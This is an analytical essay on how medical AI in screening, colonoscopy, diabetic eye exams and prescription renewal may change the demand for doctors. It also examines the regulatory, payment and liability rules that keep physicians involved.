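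Emanuel also accepts that hospitals will need some doctors however accurate AI becomes. He told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down. A hospital cannot hire those doctors at short notice, so it would have to employ them all year and give them enough patients to stay in practice.

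## Whether cheaper, earlier detection creates more medical work

One argument that AI will raise the need for doctors is that cheaper tests lead health services to test more people, which turns up more disease and more false alarms. A doctor can read a scan in a few minutes, but investigating and treating what it shows may take hours. Positive results lead to repeat scans, biopsies, visits and treatment, and doctors do most of that work. If this follow-up work grows by more hours than the software saves on testing, the country needs more doctors.

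The argument leaves out that some of these patients would have seen a doctor even without the test, but later and sicker. Treating them early might take less time.

### A worked example

Suppose a health service scans 10,000 people for a cancer that 1% of them have, and a doctor reads each scan in three minutes. The scans reveal 80 of the 100 cancers and wrongly flag 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, or 495. Each of the 575 flagged people needs one doctor-hour of follow-up, and each cancer takes ten doctor-hours to treat. These are round, invented numbers. The table shows how the total doctor-hours change when AI reads the scans.

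| | Reading | Follow-up | Treatment | Total doctor-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors read 10,000 scans | 500 | 575 | 800 | 1,875 |
| AI reads them alone, equally accurately | 0 | 575 | 800 | 1,375 |
| AI reads them alone, 10% false positives | 0 | 1,070 | 800 | 1,870 |
| AI reads them alone, 2% false positives | 0 | 278 | 800 | 1,078 |
| AI reads 20,000 scans, 5% false positives | 0 | 1,150 | 1,600 | 2,750 |

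Even if no doctor read any scans, 73% of the work would remain, so screening 36% more people would cancel out the saving. Doubling the false-positive rate would cancel out almost all of it. In the first year or two, whether doctors' hours rise depends on the number of people screened and the false-positive rate.

Over a patient's lifetime, other assumptions matter more. Using AI to screen 10,000 people who would otherwise have gone unscreened takes 1,375 doctor-hours. Without screening, the 80 cancers among them would eventually have caused symptoms. If each then took 30 hours to treat, doctors would have spent 2,400 hours on them, so screening would save 1,025 hours.

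If a late cancer takes only 15 hours to treat, screening adds 175 hours instead. It adds the same amount if a late cancer takes 30 hours but half of the 80 cancers would never have caused symptoms. Screening breaks even when a late cancer takes about 17 hours and all 80 would have caused symptoms, or when a late cancer takes 30 hours and about 43% never would have. Whether earlier detection creates lasting work therefore depends on how much longer late disease takes to treat than early disease, and on how much of the disease doctors find would have stayed harmless.

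### Computer-aided mammography

In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration approved the first software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with such software, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74% of US mammograms.

Computer-aided detection software for mammograms created more medical work without finding more cancers. Works in Progress describes a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002, in which doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. In a review that compared the software with a second human reader, the software led to 10% more callbacks and no more detected cancers, while a second reader found more cancers with slightly fewer callbacks. Medicare kept paying extra for use of the software until 2018,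 so useless follow-up work can continue for a long time if someone pays for it.

Today's software is much better than the older programs, and in Sweden's MASAI trial it increased cancer detection far more than recalls. The older programs show how badly a tool can perform when it increases only false positives, but they don't reliably predict how current ones will perform.

### Polyps and repeat colonoscopies

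In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube through the bowel and removes any polyps, small growths that occasionally turn into cancer. AI software draws a box on the monitor around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still performs the whole procedure, so the software saves no time. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a Taiwanese trial of 1,356 patients, found that doctors took 0.8 minutes longer to withdraw the camera when they used the software.

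Most of the extra work comes later. Doctors schedule the next colonoscopy according to how many adenomas, the precancerous type of polyp, they removed. An advanced adenoma is a large or especially abnormal one. The rules, slightly simplified, differ between America and Europe:

| Adenomas removed | Next colonoscopy, United States | Next colonoscopy, Europe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, or 1–2 that are not advanced | 10 years | 10 years |
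| 3–4 that are not advanced | 3 years | 10 years |
| 5 or more, or any advanced one | 3 years | 3 years |

Mori, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Colonoscopy Surveillance After Polyp Removal*, pooled nine randomised trials with 5,796 patients and applied the American and European follow-up rules to the same results. AI raised the share of patients due for another colonoscopy in three years from 8.4% to 11.3% under the American rules and from 6.1% to 7.4% under the European rules. More than half of the extra colonoscopies under the American rules came from patients with three or four small adenomas, who would not be due back for ten years under the European rules.

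*Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100,000 Europeans in their sixties for ten years after a screening colonoscopy. For every 10,000 people, AI led to 637 more having a repeat colonoscopy (3,282 instead of 2,645) and 11 fewer developing bowel cancer (71 instead of 82). If a colonoscopy takes a doctor 45 minutes including the report, the extra ones take about 480 hours. Slower withdrawal during the 10,000 initial colonoscopies adds about 130 hours. To offset this, each prevented cancer would have to save doctors about 55 hours of surgery, ward rounds and chemotherapy appointments, which is possible but on the high side. The effect on cancer is also very uncertain, ranging from 43 fewer cases to 21 more per 10,000 people.

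AI adds much less work in a programme like England's, which offers screening colonoscopies only to people with traces of blood in a stool sample. Hassan and colleagues estimated that for every 10,000 people in such a programme, AI would lead to 82 more people having repeat colonoscopies and only five fewer cancers. The increase in repeat colonoscopies is probably small because more than half of the participants would need one anyway.

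Some doctors find no more polyps with AI. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, experienced doctors in Europe and Canada found adenomas in 38.4% of patients when they used AI and 37.7% when they didn't. Other doctors find more polyps with AI, but most of the extra ones are tiny. Hsu and colleagues found that AI raised the number of adenomas per patient from 1.20 to 1.41. The number of advanced adenomas rose only from 0.24 to 0.26, which could be chance.

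Professional bodies have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against the software in 2025. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) weakly recommends it, while warning of more overdiagnosis and more repeat colonoscopies. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on what to pay for. Its guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), published in March, lets hospitals use six products for four years while the companies collect evidence. NICE's committee noted that its economic model left out the extra colonoscopies and laboratory work.

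The OperA trial, which began in 2022 and is due to include 200,000 patients in 13 countries, should show whether finding more polyps prevents cancer, according to The Hospitalist's *Artificial intelligence applications in colonoscopy*.

Limited capacity may restrict the extra work before the evidence is available. England wants to offer colonoscopies at a lower level of blood in stool samples, which would find more cancers. Stephen Kinnock, a health minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the health service had first modelled the staff and equipment it would need, according to Parallel Parliament's *Bowel Cancer* (2026). Where doctors are scarce, a health service may not test more people even if the test becomes cheaper.

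### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina without symptoms and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment often prevents the blindness, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations, but many patients never go. Autonomous AI can examine a photograph of the retina during an ordinary diabetes appointment and give a result before the patient leaves.

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 American patients aged 8 to 21 to this examination or to a referral to an eye-care provider, with advice on why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had been screened, compared with 22% of the referral group. The software flagged 25 patients, 16 of whom then saw an eye-care provider. In the referral group, 18 patients saw one, and none of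 them had diabetic retinopathy.

Eye-care providers therefore saw about as many patients from each group, although the AI group had more than four times as many examinations. The software replaced visits by healthy people with visits by people who were more likely to be ill. Compared with a retina specialist's reading of the photographs, it missed nobody but had a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that 15 of its 25 flags were false alarms. Any increase in eye doctors' work would come from treating disease that remained undiagnosed in the referral group.

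The effect is different if clinics previously referred few patients. At Johns Hopkins, an American hospital group, eye testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the software than at other clinics, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*. Patients also seem more likely to act on an immediate result. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend an eye appointment after AI screening as under the usual arrangements. The studies varied widely, and some clinics also telephoned patients or sent reminders. A Rwandan trial isolated the effect of speed by using AI to decide referrals in both groups. Of the referred patients who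 learned the result at once, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those who waited three to five days.

Much of this extra work is useful. In a Spanish programme, software recommended referring some patients whose photographs family doctors had graded as showing only mild disease. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* reports that an ophthalmologist reviewed 328 of these cases and agreed with the software on 306 (93%). But the amount of extra work can be large. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports that software flagged one in three patients under 65 and one in two with type 1 diabetes, partly because reflections in young people's eyes looked like disease.

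AI can also save eye specialists time in their own clinics. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, researchers randomly chose the days on which an eye clinic used AI to examine patients with diabetes. The clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist-hour on those days, compared with 1.14 on other days. This cut specialist time per patient by 28%, so referrals would have to grow by 40% before the clinic needed more specialists.

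*Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an American analysis in which fewer than 5% of people with diabetes had an AI eye examination between 2019 and 2023. Those who did were more likely to get a referral and to have confirmed disease.

### Findings that nobody was looking for

Opportunistic screening is the most extreme case of a cheap test, because the scan already exists. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) lists what software can now detect in images that doctors ordered for other reasons. An ordinary chest X-ray can reveal signs of type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis and a weak heart. A mammogram can indicate the risk of heart disease, and a retinal photograph the risk of stroke or kidney disease. Topol adds that these abilities need more validation and that it is uncertain when they will reach medical practice.

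Langlotz estimates that checking these extra findings would add about 2% to radiologists' reading time, but the follow-up could take far longer. Suppose a hospital does 10,000 chest scans a year, and software finds calcium in the heart arteries of 1,000 people who did not know they had it. At half a minute each, a radiologist could confirm the findings in about eight hours a year. Family doctors would need about 333 hours to spend 20 minutes with each person discussing cholesterol drugs.

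A conversation about cholesterol might prevent a heart attack, but a small, vague shadow on the pancreas could lead to years of repeat scans for a patient who was never in danger. Both create work for doctors. Whether hospitals switch on these detection features will depend partly on who has to deal with the results, and a family doctor with a full patient list has good reason to object.

### Useful work and overdiagnosis

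A false positive usually ends when a second test finds nothing. Overdiagnosis, the detection of a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient, leads to treatment and perhaps years of checks. A doctor cannot recognise it in an individual patient, because once a surgeon removes an abnormality, nobody knows whether it would have caused harm.

Researchers look for overdiagnosis in groups of patients rather than in individuals. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, each extra cancer it finds now should mean one fewer later. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening than the comparison group, but only 11 fewer women in the AI group then developed cancer before their next screen. The other 65 may be cancers that would have turned up at later screens, in which case future rounds should find fewer in the AI group. If they do not, some of the extra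 cancers were overdiagnosed. Two or three more rounds would mostly answer the question.

The evidence of overdiagnosis is stronger for polyps. An expert told NICE's committee that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimetres become cancer, so removing 1,000 of them prevents less than one cancer on average. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites an analysis of 28 trials in which doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless. Mori and colleagues note that recent studies have tended to find no raised cancer risk in people with three or four small adenomas, the group that accounts for most of the extra American colonoscopies.

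Guideline writers can remove this kind of work by changing the recommended interval between colonoscopies. If the United States adopted the European interval for those patients, the extra three-year colonoscopies due to AI would fall from 2.9 to 1.3 per 100 patients. Seth Gross, the senior author of Mori and colleagues' study, told The Hospitalist that longer intervals in recent guidelines might balance out the extra colonoscopies. An employer would be unwise to hire doctors for work that may disappear when the guidelines are next revised. Work that prevents blindness is more secure, because insurers cannot easily argue that patients do not need it.

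### Fewer false alarms and longer intervals

AI can also cut follow-up work, most of all where non-specialists now refer too many people. At an eye unit in Southampton, England, 74.2% of patients referred with suspected macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, had no treatable form of it, according to *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*. The researchers' AI model judged the urgency of such cases better than opticians did. If software halved the unnecessary referrals, the clinic would have 37% fewer new patients to assess.

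Software can also settle cases before they reach a specialist. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, tested a rule under which AI cleared photographs it judged normal and ophthalmologists looked only at the rest. For diabetic eye disease, they had to look at no more than 8% of the images. The share of diseased eyes caught fell from 91.7% to 88.4%, so about three more in every hundred would be missed. Park works for VUNO, a Korean company that makes such software.

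Longer intervals between tests would reduce both reading and follow-up. According to Topol, some AI models can identify women whose mammograms look normal but who have a high risk of breast cancer over the next five years. A programme could use such risk estimates to screen low-risk women less often. For example, a programme that screens 10,000 women every two years does 5,000 mammograms a year. If it instead screened the 60% at lowest risk every four years, the 10% at highest risk every year and the rest every two years, it would do 4,000 a year, a cut of 20%, and false alarms would also fall. For bowel cancer, AI models that combine several kinds of risk information are mostly still being developed and validated, according to *Toward Precision Colorectal Cancer Screening*.

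The work saved by treating disease earlier is the hardest to measure. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* mentions fewer emergency admissions and fewer advanced bowel cancers as possible savings from AI colonoscopy, but doesn't quantify them. Researchers usually count cancers, visits or costs, and rarely compare the hours surgeons and oncologists spend on early and late cases. Without that comparison, no one can say whether the worked example's 30 hours for a late cancer is too high or too low.

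### Which doctors get the work

Time saved in one specialty often becomes work in another, and the MASAI results show how this could happen. AI saved the trial's radiologists roughly 720 hours, after allowing for the extra recalls. If each of the 76 extra cancers took surgeons, oncologists and pathologists more than about nine and a half hours to treat, AI would have added more doctor time than it saved, at least in the trial's first years. The radiologists whose reading the software replaced would have done almost none of the extra work.

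| Use of AI | Doctors who save time | Doctors who may get more work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing a second reading of mammograms | Radiologists | Breast surgeons, oncologists, pathologists |
| Finding polyps in colonoscopy | None | Gastroenterologists, pathologists |
| Eye photographs at diabetes appointments | Eye specialists, who examine fewer healthy eyes | Eye specialists, who treat more disease |
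| Extra findings on existing scans | None | Family doctors, cardiologists |

A country could therefore need the same total number of doctors but fewer radiologists and more eye surgeons. A radiologist needs years of further training to become an eye surgeon, so a shortage in one specialty and falling pay in another could last for a decade.

AI may also take over parts of the follow-up. Some colonoscopy software classifies polyps as dangerous or harmless, which could let doctors leave harmless ones in place or discard them without laboratory testing. NICE restricts this use to research, because the evidence is limited and some programs class a type of polyp that can become cancerous as insignificant. AI might also handle much of the work that opportunistic screening creates, since it does well in trials at adjusting drugs for blood pressure or diabetes.

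In the worked example, if AI reads the scans and also halves follow-up time, doctors spend 1,088 hours per 10,000 people, and the service would have to screen 72% more people to bring their workload back to the original 1,875 hours. If AI did all the follow-up and doctors only gave treatment, the service would have to screen 134% more.

### How long the extra work lasts

The first round of screening creates more work than later rounds because it finds disease that has built up over years. Suppose 25 people in every 10,000 develop the cancer in the example each year, and it takes four years to cause symptoms. At any time, 100 people have it without knowing. The first screen finds 80 of them, and treating them takes doctors 800 hours. After that, yearly screening can find at most 25 a year on average, the number of new cases.

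If screening caught all 25 cancers early, treating them would take 250 hours a year. Following up those patients and about 500 false alarms would take another 525 hours, for a total of 775. Before screening began, doctors spent 750 hours a year treating 25 late cases, so the need for doctors would hardly change. About two-thirds of the hours would go to false alarms. Screening every two years would halve the false alarms and bring the total to about 525 hours, well below the original 750, provided it still caught the cancers early.

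Screening adds patients in the long run only if it finds people who would never have had treatment. These include people who are overdiagnosed and people who are ill but would have gone without care, as many people with diabetes now do until they lose their sight.

The argument that earlier detection creates more medical work is strongest for diabetic eye disease, because many people have it without knowing, treatment helps them, and a specialist must do parts of the treatment. Eye doctors could get more work for many years where clinics screen few patients today, and less where AI mainly replaces routine referrals of healthy people.

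For bowel polyps, AI will probably add colonoscopies over the next three to ten years in countries that follow the American rules. This increase lasts only until guideline writers lengthen the intervals between colonoscopies or the OperA trial shows how many cancers the extra ones prevent. For breast cancer, the extra treatment comes early and should shrink in later screening rounds, unless much of it is for overdiagnosed cancers. Heart and metabolic risks found on existing scans could involve the most people, but drugs treat most of these risks, and software or nurses could do much of the prescribing and monitoring.

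## How law, payment and liability keep doctors involved

In the screening example, software read 10,000 scans without a doctor looking at them. An American hospital would find that hard to do today, however good its software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what software may do without a doctor, Medicare decides whose work it pays for, malpractice insurers decide whose mistakes they cover, and each state decides who may practise medicine. The hospital has to satisfy all of them, so loosening one rule may free no doctor time.

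### What the FDA lets software decide

The FDA regulates medical software as a device and treats it differently depending on whether a doctor or the software makes the decision. According to Works in Progress, a licensed physician must read the scan and sign the report when a hospital uses an assistive or triage tool, but not when it uses an autonomous one.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* covers software that helps judge whether a lump is cancer, and it leaves diagnosis and treatment decisions to "the clinical user." The maker must show that doctors read scans better with the software than without it. The maker must also test the software alone, but even if those results were excellent, a hospital that let the software pass scans as normal without a doctor reading them would be using it outside its clearance.

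The maker of an autonomous tool must show that the tool will refuse any image that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or lies outside what it can judge. The FDA requires more of autonomous tools because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. According to Works in Progress, makers need new approval whenever they retrain a model, which keeps approved products behind the best available ones. One exception is a class the FDA (2026) now has for software that measures features on scans, in which the maker gets approval in advance for a plan of future changes.

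A petition on behalf of the radiology company Harrison.ai also asked the FDA to loosen its review of assistive tools by letting any maker with one cleared detection product launch similar ones without a new review, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The RSNA, a radiologists' society, objected that companies had trained most imaging models on old data and seldom tested them in prospective trials. The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, citing uneven performance, false results and the limits of monitoring products already on sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

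AI's role in American radiology is small, at about 1% of diagnostic tasks, according to Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. The company blames regulation, but the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, so its reviews can hardly be the main obstacle. The petition for a 510(k) exemption also covered only tools that a doctor uses, so granting it would have given radiologists more assistance without delegating any of their work to AI.

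### Paying for a doctor's reading

Medicare pays for the interpretation of a scan only if a physician does it and writes a report for the patient's record, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions for payment*. CGS Administrators, a contractor that processes Medicare claims, asks for a signed report in its *Diagnostic Imaging Resources* (2025). An older contractor policy, reproduced in a forum post on AAPC's *Medicare Part B Policy Palmetto GBA MAC*, requires the report to be "more than a repetition of a computerized interpretation." A radiologist who signed software-drafted reports without reading them would break that policy, although an auditor could rarely prove it.

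Medicare's fees also discourage delegation to software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, bases them on the resources each service requires, including the doctor's work (CMS, 2026). Suppose Medicare pays $10 for reading an X-ray and the radiologist's time costs the hospital $8. If software clears the image instead, the hospital saves $8 but loses the $10 fee. A hospital with a fixed yearly budget would save the $8 without losing a fee, so delegation suits publicly funded systems with fixed budgets better than systems paid for each scan.

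When AI assists a doctor, the incentive is reversed. The fee stays the same when a radiologist reads faster, so the practice keeps the saving until Medicare cuts the fee. According to *CY 2026 PFS Final Rule Review*, CMS made a 2.5% cut from 2026 to the value it assigns to the doctor's work in most services not billed by time. CMS justified the cut on the grounds that this work had been overvalued in the past. Similar cuts would be one way to pass AI's savings on to the payer.

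Medicare may start paying for software directly. In July 2026 CMS proposed a "Software as a Medical Service" framework for hospital outpatient care (Ropes & Gray, *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules*, 2026). It also proposed a similar change for laboratory tests that consist only of an algorithm. CMS has also asked the public whether AI is an input to a physician's service or a separate service, according to Epstein Becker Green's *When AI Becomes Part of Medicine*. If it were a separate service, the hospital in the example would no longer lose the whole $10.

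### Who pays for a mistake

About a third of American malpractice payouts are for diagnostic errors, and insurers are reluctant to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Works in Progress quotes a common contract clause under which "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software." The insurer Berkley sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion."

Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once. Suppose a radiologist reads 15,000 scans a year and, for one month, misses something serious in one scan in 1,000. That harms about one patient. If software that reads for 100 such radiologists has the same fault for a month, it harms about 125. The error rate per scan is the same, but the insurer has to pay all the claims at once, and it has no long record of past claims to help it set a price.

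The doctor's signature is therefore valuable apart from the accuracy of the reading, because it makes the diagnosis insurable. Public attitudes also help keep doctors involved. Emanuel told Southwick that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine.

### Diabetic eye screening, where software may decide alone

One kind of software has passed all these tests in the United States. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect diabetic retinopathy with no clinician interpreting the photographs. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) limits its use to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, so it would exclude the children in the American trial described earlier. The software detects only retinopathy that is more than mild.

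A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye with one approved camera. Staff need training but no experience of eye imaging, according to Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA records. If glare, small pupils or poor focus spoil the photographs, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye-care professional. The software does not have to detect other eye diseases that a doctor would notice in the same photograph.

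The maker, Digital Diagnostics, carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse the clinic for damages if the software misclassifies a patient. The promise holds only if the clinic follows the FDA's label exactly. If a nurse uses the software on a patient already diagnosed with the disease it screens for, the clinic bears the risk.

Payment took longer. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains US billing codes, added code 92229 in 2021 for a retinal photograph that software analyzes and reports on. Medicare's fee for it, roughly $40 to $50, includes no payment for a doctor's work.

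The first product also made it easier for later ones to get clearance. The FDA has since cleared devices from Eyenuk and AEYE Health as "substantially equivalent," according to its *TPLC* database. Eyenuk's software may also screen people previously diagnosed with mild disease.

Yet in the analysis mentioned earlier, fewer than 5% of Americans with diabetes had an AI eye examination between 2019 and 2023. Cost may partly explain this. Suppose a camera costs $15,000 and the clinic keeps $20 of each fee after paying for the software. The clinic would need 750 examinations to recover the price, which would take a family doctor with 200 diabetic patients almost four years at one examination per patient per year. Removing the legal barriers to other autonomous tools may therefore affect the number of doctors only slowly.

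### Europe's clearances and oversight duties

The European Union has cleared software to report some scans without a radiologist. In 2022 Oxipit won clearance for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the others to radiologists, as *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reported. More than four years later, reliable figures on how many hospitals use it this way are scarce.

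In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won a similar clearance for breast screening, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Its software reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each of the rest. A monitoring system returns a clinic to full human reading if recall or cancer detection rates move outside set limits.

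Software that clears mammograms without a radiologist could greatly reduce the number of readings where two radiologists now read every image. A programme of 100,000 mammograms needs 200,000 readings. If software cleared half of the mammograms, the programme would need 100,000 readings with two radiologists on each of the rest, or 50,000 with one. These are cuts of 50% and 75%, compared with about 44% in MASAI, where a radiologist still looked at every woman's images.

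The evidence for letting AI clear women without a radiologist is weaker than the regulatory clearance suggests. Vara relies on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with Vara's software and 5.7 without it. Radiologists in PRAIM read every case and chose when to use the AI, so the study did not test software that clears women alone. Whether screening programmes adopt this use will depend on national guidelines, some of which bar it.

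The European Union's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include most AI in medical devices. An amendment now in force postpones this duty until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of the original 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Medical devices did not get the exemption that machinery did, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*. But assessors can check oversight as part of a device's ordinary approval.

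The Act's oversight duty protects fewer doctors' jobs than its name implies. People must be able to monitor a system, understand its limits and override it, but a doctor need not look at every case. Vara says its monitoring system provides the oversight the Act requires. If regulators accept that, one team could oversee the software for dozens of clinics.

### Utah's prescription pilot and the bills to license AI

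In January 2026 Utah waived its rules to let a chatbot from Doctronic renew prescriptions. The patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their health, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The software is not allowed to prescribe new drugs, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

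The pilot has saved less doctor time than the headlines implied. In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every renewal, although the company expected to automate the process fully soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents in about the first three months. After five months, reviewing clinicians had agreed with the software in most cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

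Those results cannot rule out rare harm. The plan was for doctors to review the software's output for the first 250 patients. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, by the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of patients. Renewing a drug can be dangerous when a patient's kidneys have failed or another doctor has added a drug that interacts with it, and a small pilot will include few such patients.

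Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for a halt to the pilot. The board complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the state signed it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot, finding that the software was "operating safely at the standard of care," as Hooper Lundy reports. The ACP, which represents American internal medicine doctors, opposes any move to full automation without independent evidence that it is safe. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

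Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, but attempts to write autonomous AI into permanent law have not got far:

- Iowa's House Study Bill 766 would license companies to run clinical AI services under a new "board of autonomous medical practice." BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) lists it as in committee since 18 March 2026.
- Idaho's House Bill 945 would create a similar board. It went to committee on 25 March 2026, and FastDemocracy's *H 945* (2026) records no votes.
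- The federal Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if both the state and the FDA allowed it. It had no cosponsors by April 2026, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

Other states are restricting the use of AI in health care. Holland & Knight (2026) cites Maine and Arizona as examples of states that restrict autonomous clinical decisions or require doctors to tell patients about AI. Georgia bars health insurers from using AI to refuse care unless a licensed provider reviews the decision.

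### The New York hospital chief's proposal

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. On 25 March 2026, he told a panel that hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took on the regulatory challenge. He wants AI to read mammograms first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. His hospitals could not yet do this, and he asked his fellow chief executives why they should not press New York to allow it.

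Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes to Katz the claim that AI is "better than human beings" at finding breast cancers, but Radiology Business attributes it to another panellist, David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network in Westchester. Lubarsky also said that when his AI gives a woman at ordinary risk a negative result, it is wrong about three times in 10,000. That is surprisingly low compared with the MASAI trial, in which about 16 to 18 women in every 10,000 developed breast cancer between screens even though radiologists had read all their mammograms. Lubarsky's figure probably leaves out cancers that appeared later.

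Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, in San Diego, predicted that AI-only reading would immediately kill patients, though breast-screening trials so far have found little evidence of harm on that scale. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

Changing New York's rules would not be enough, because the federal Mammography Quality Standards Act requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, and Medicare would still pay only for a physician's reading.

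### Safety, accountability and incomes

EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, a social network for doctors, in which 99% wanted physicians to have final authority over AI recommendations and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. Professional bodies argue that someone has to be held responsible for mistakes, and that a patient's other illnesses or wishes may make the standard answer wrong.

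Critics reply that such rules protect doctors' incomes or, as Emanuel and Khosla argue, that a doctor who overrules better software makes care worse. The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank whose template inspired the Iowa bill, makes the first criticism part of its proposed legislation. Under its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), regulation must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents, and any rule that limits what AI may do needs a two-thirds vote of the new board. The two-thirds requirement would make it harder for the board to restrict AI in response to lobbying, but also in response to evidence of harm. The August version, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), partly answers the accountability objection by requiring insurance equivalent to malpractice cover and preserving the patient's right to human review.

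Motives are hard to separate, because a doctor worried about patients and a doctor worried about pay would both want a doctor's signature required. Katz, Harrison.ai and Doctronic also have money at stake. The rules are easier to judge one at a time. Requiring software to refuse a blurred photograph protects patients and earns doctors little, while refusing to pay for any reading made without a doctor, however accurate, protects doctors' incomes, whether or not anyone intended it to.

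### What would happen to doctor numbers without each rule

Better evidence would change some of these rules almost automatically. The FDA clears products that pass its tests, insurers change their prices as claims data arrive, and screening programmes revise their guidelines after trials. Other rules would stay in place until a legislature or agency changed them, even if the software made no mistakes.

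| Rule | Would better evidence change it? | Likely effect if only this rule went |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA limits on autonomous software | Yes | Small, because Medicare would still pay for a doctor's reading |
| Malpractice exclusions | Yes, slowly | Small, because few tools have clearance to work alone |
| European screening guidelines | Yes | Half to three-quarters fewer mammogram readings in programmes that adopt AI clearance |
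| Medicare's physician reading | Only if CMS or Congress acts | Small until the FDA clears more software |
| State licensing and prescribing laws | Only if lawmakers act | Fewer renewals and simple visits for family doctors |
| EU oversight duty | Only if lawmakers act | Small, because it does not require a doctor for each case |

The effect would be much larger if the American rules were all removed at once. On Langlotz's assumptions, AI cuts radiologists' hours by about 23% without delegation and 33% with it. If imaging grows by 41% in five years, the country would need about 9% more radiologists if the rules still required a doctor for every scan, and about 5% fewer if they allowed delegation.

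The same holds for visits. If AI handled one visit in ten, under the earlier assumptions, the country would still need 8% more doctors by 2036 to meet the 13% growth in demand that the AAMC expects. If AI handled half, the country would need about 21% fewer. No American state is close to allowing that, and patients would have to accept it too.

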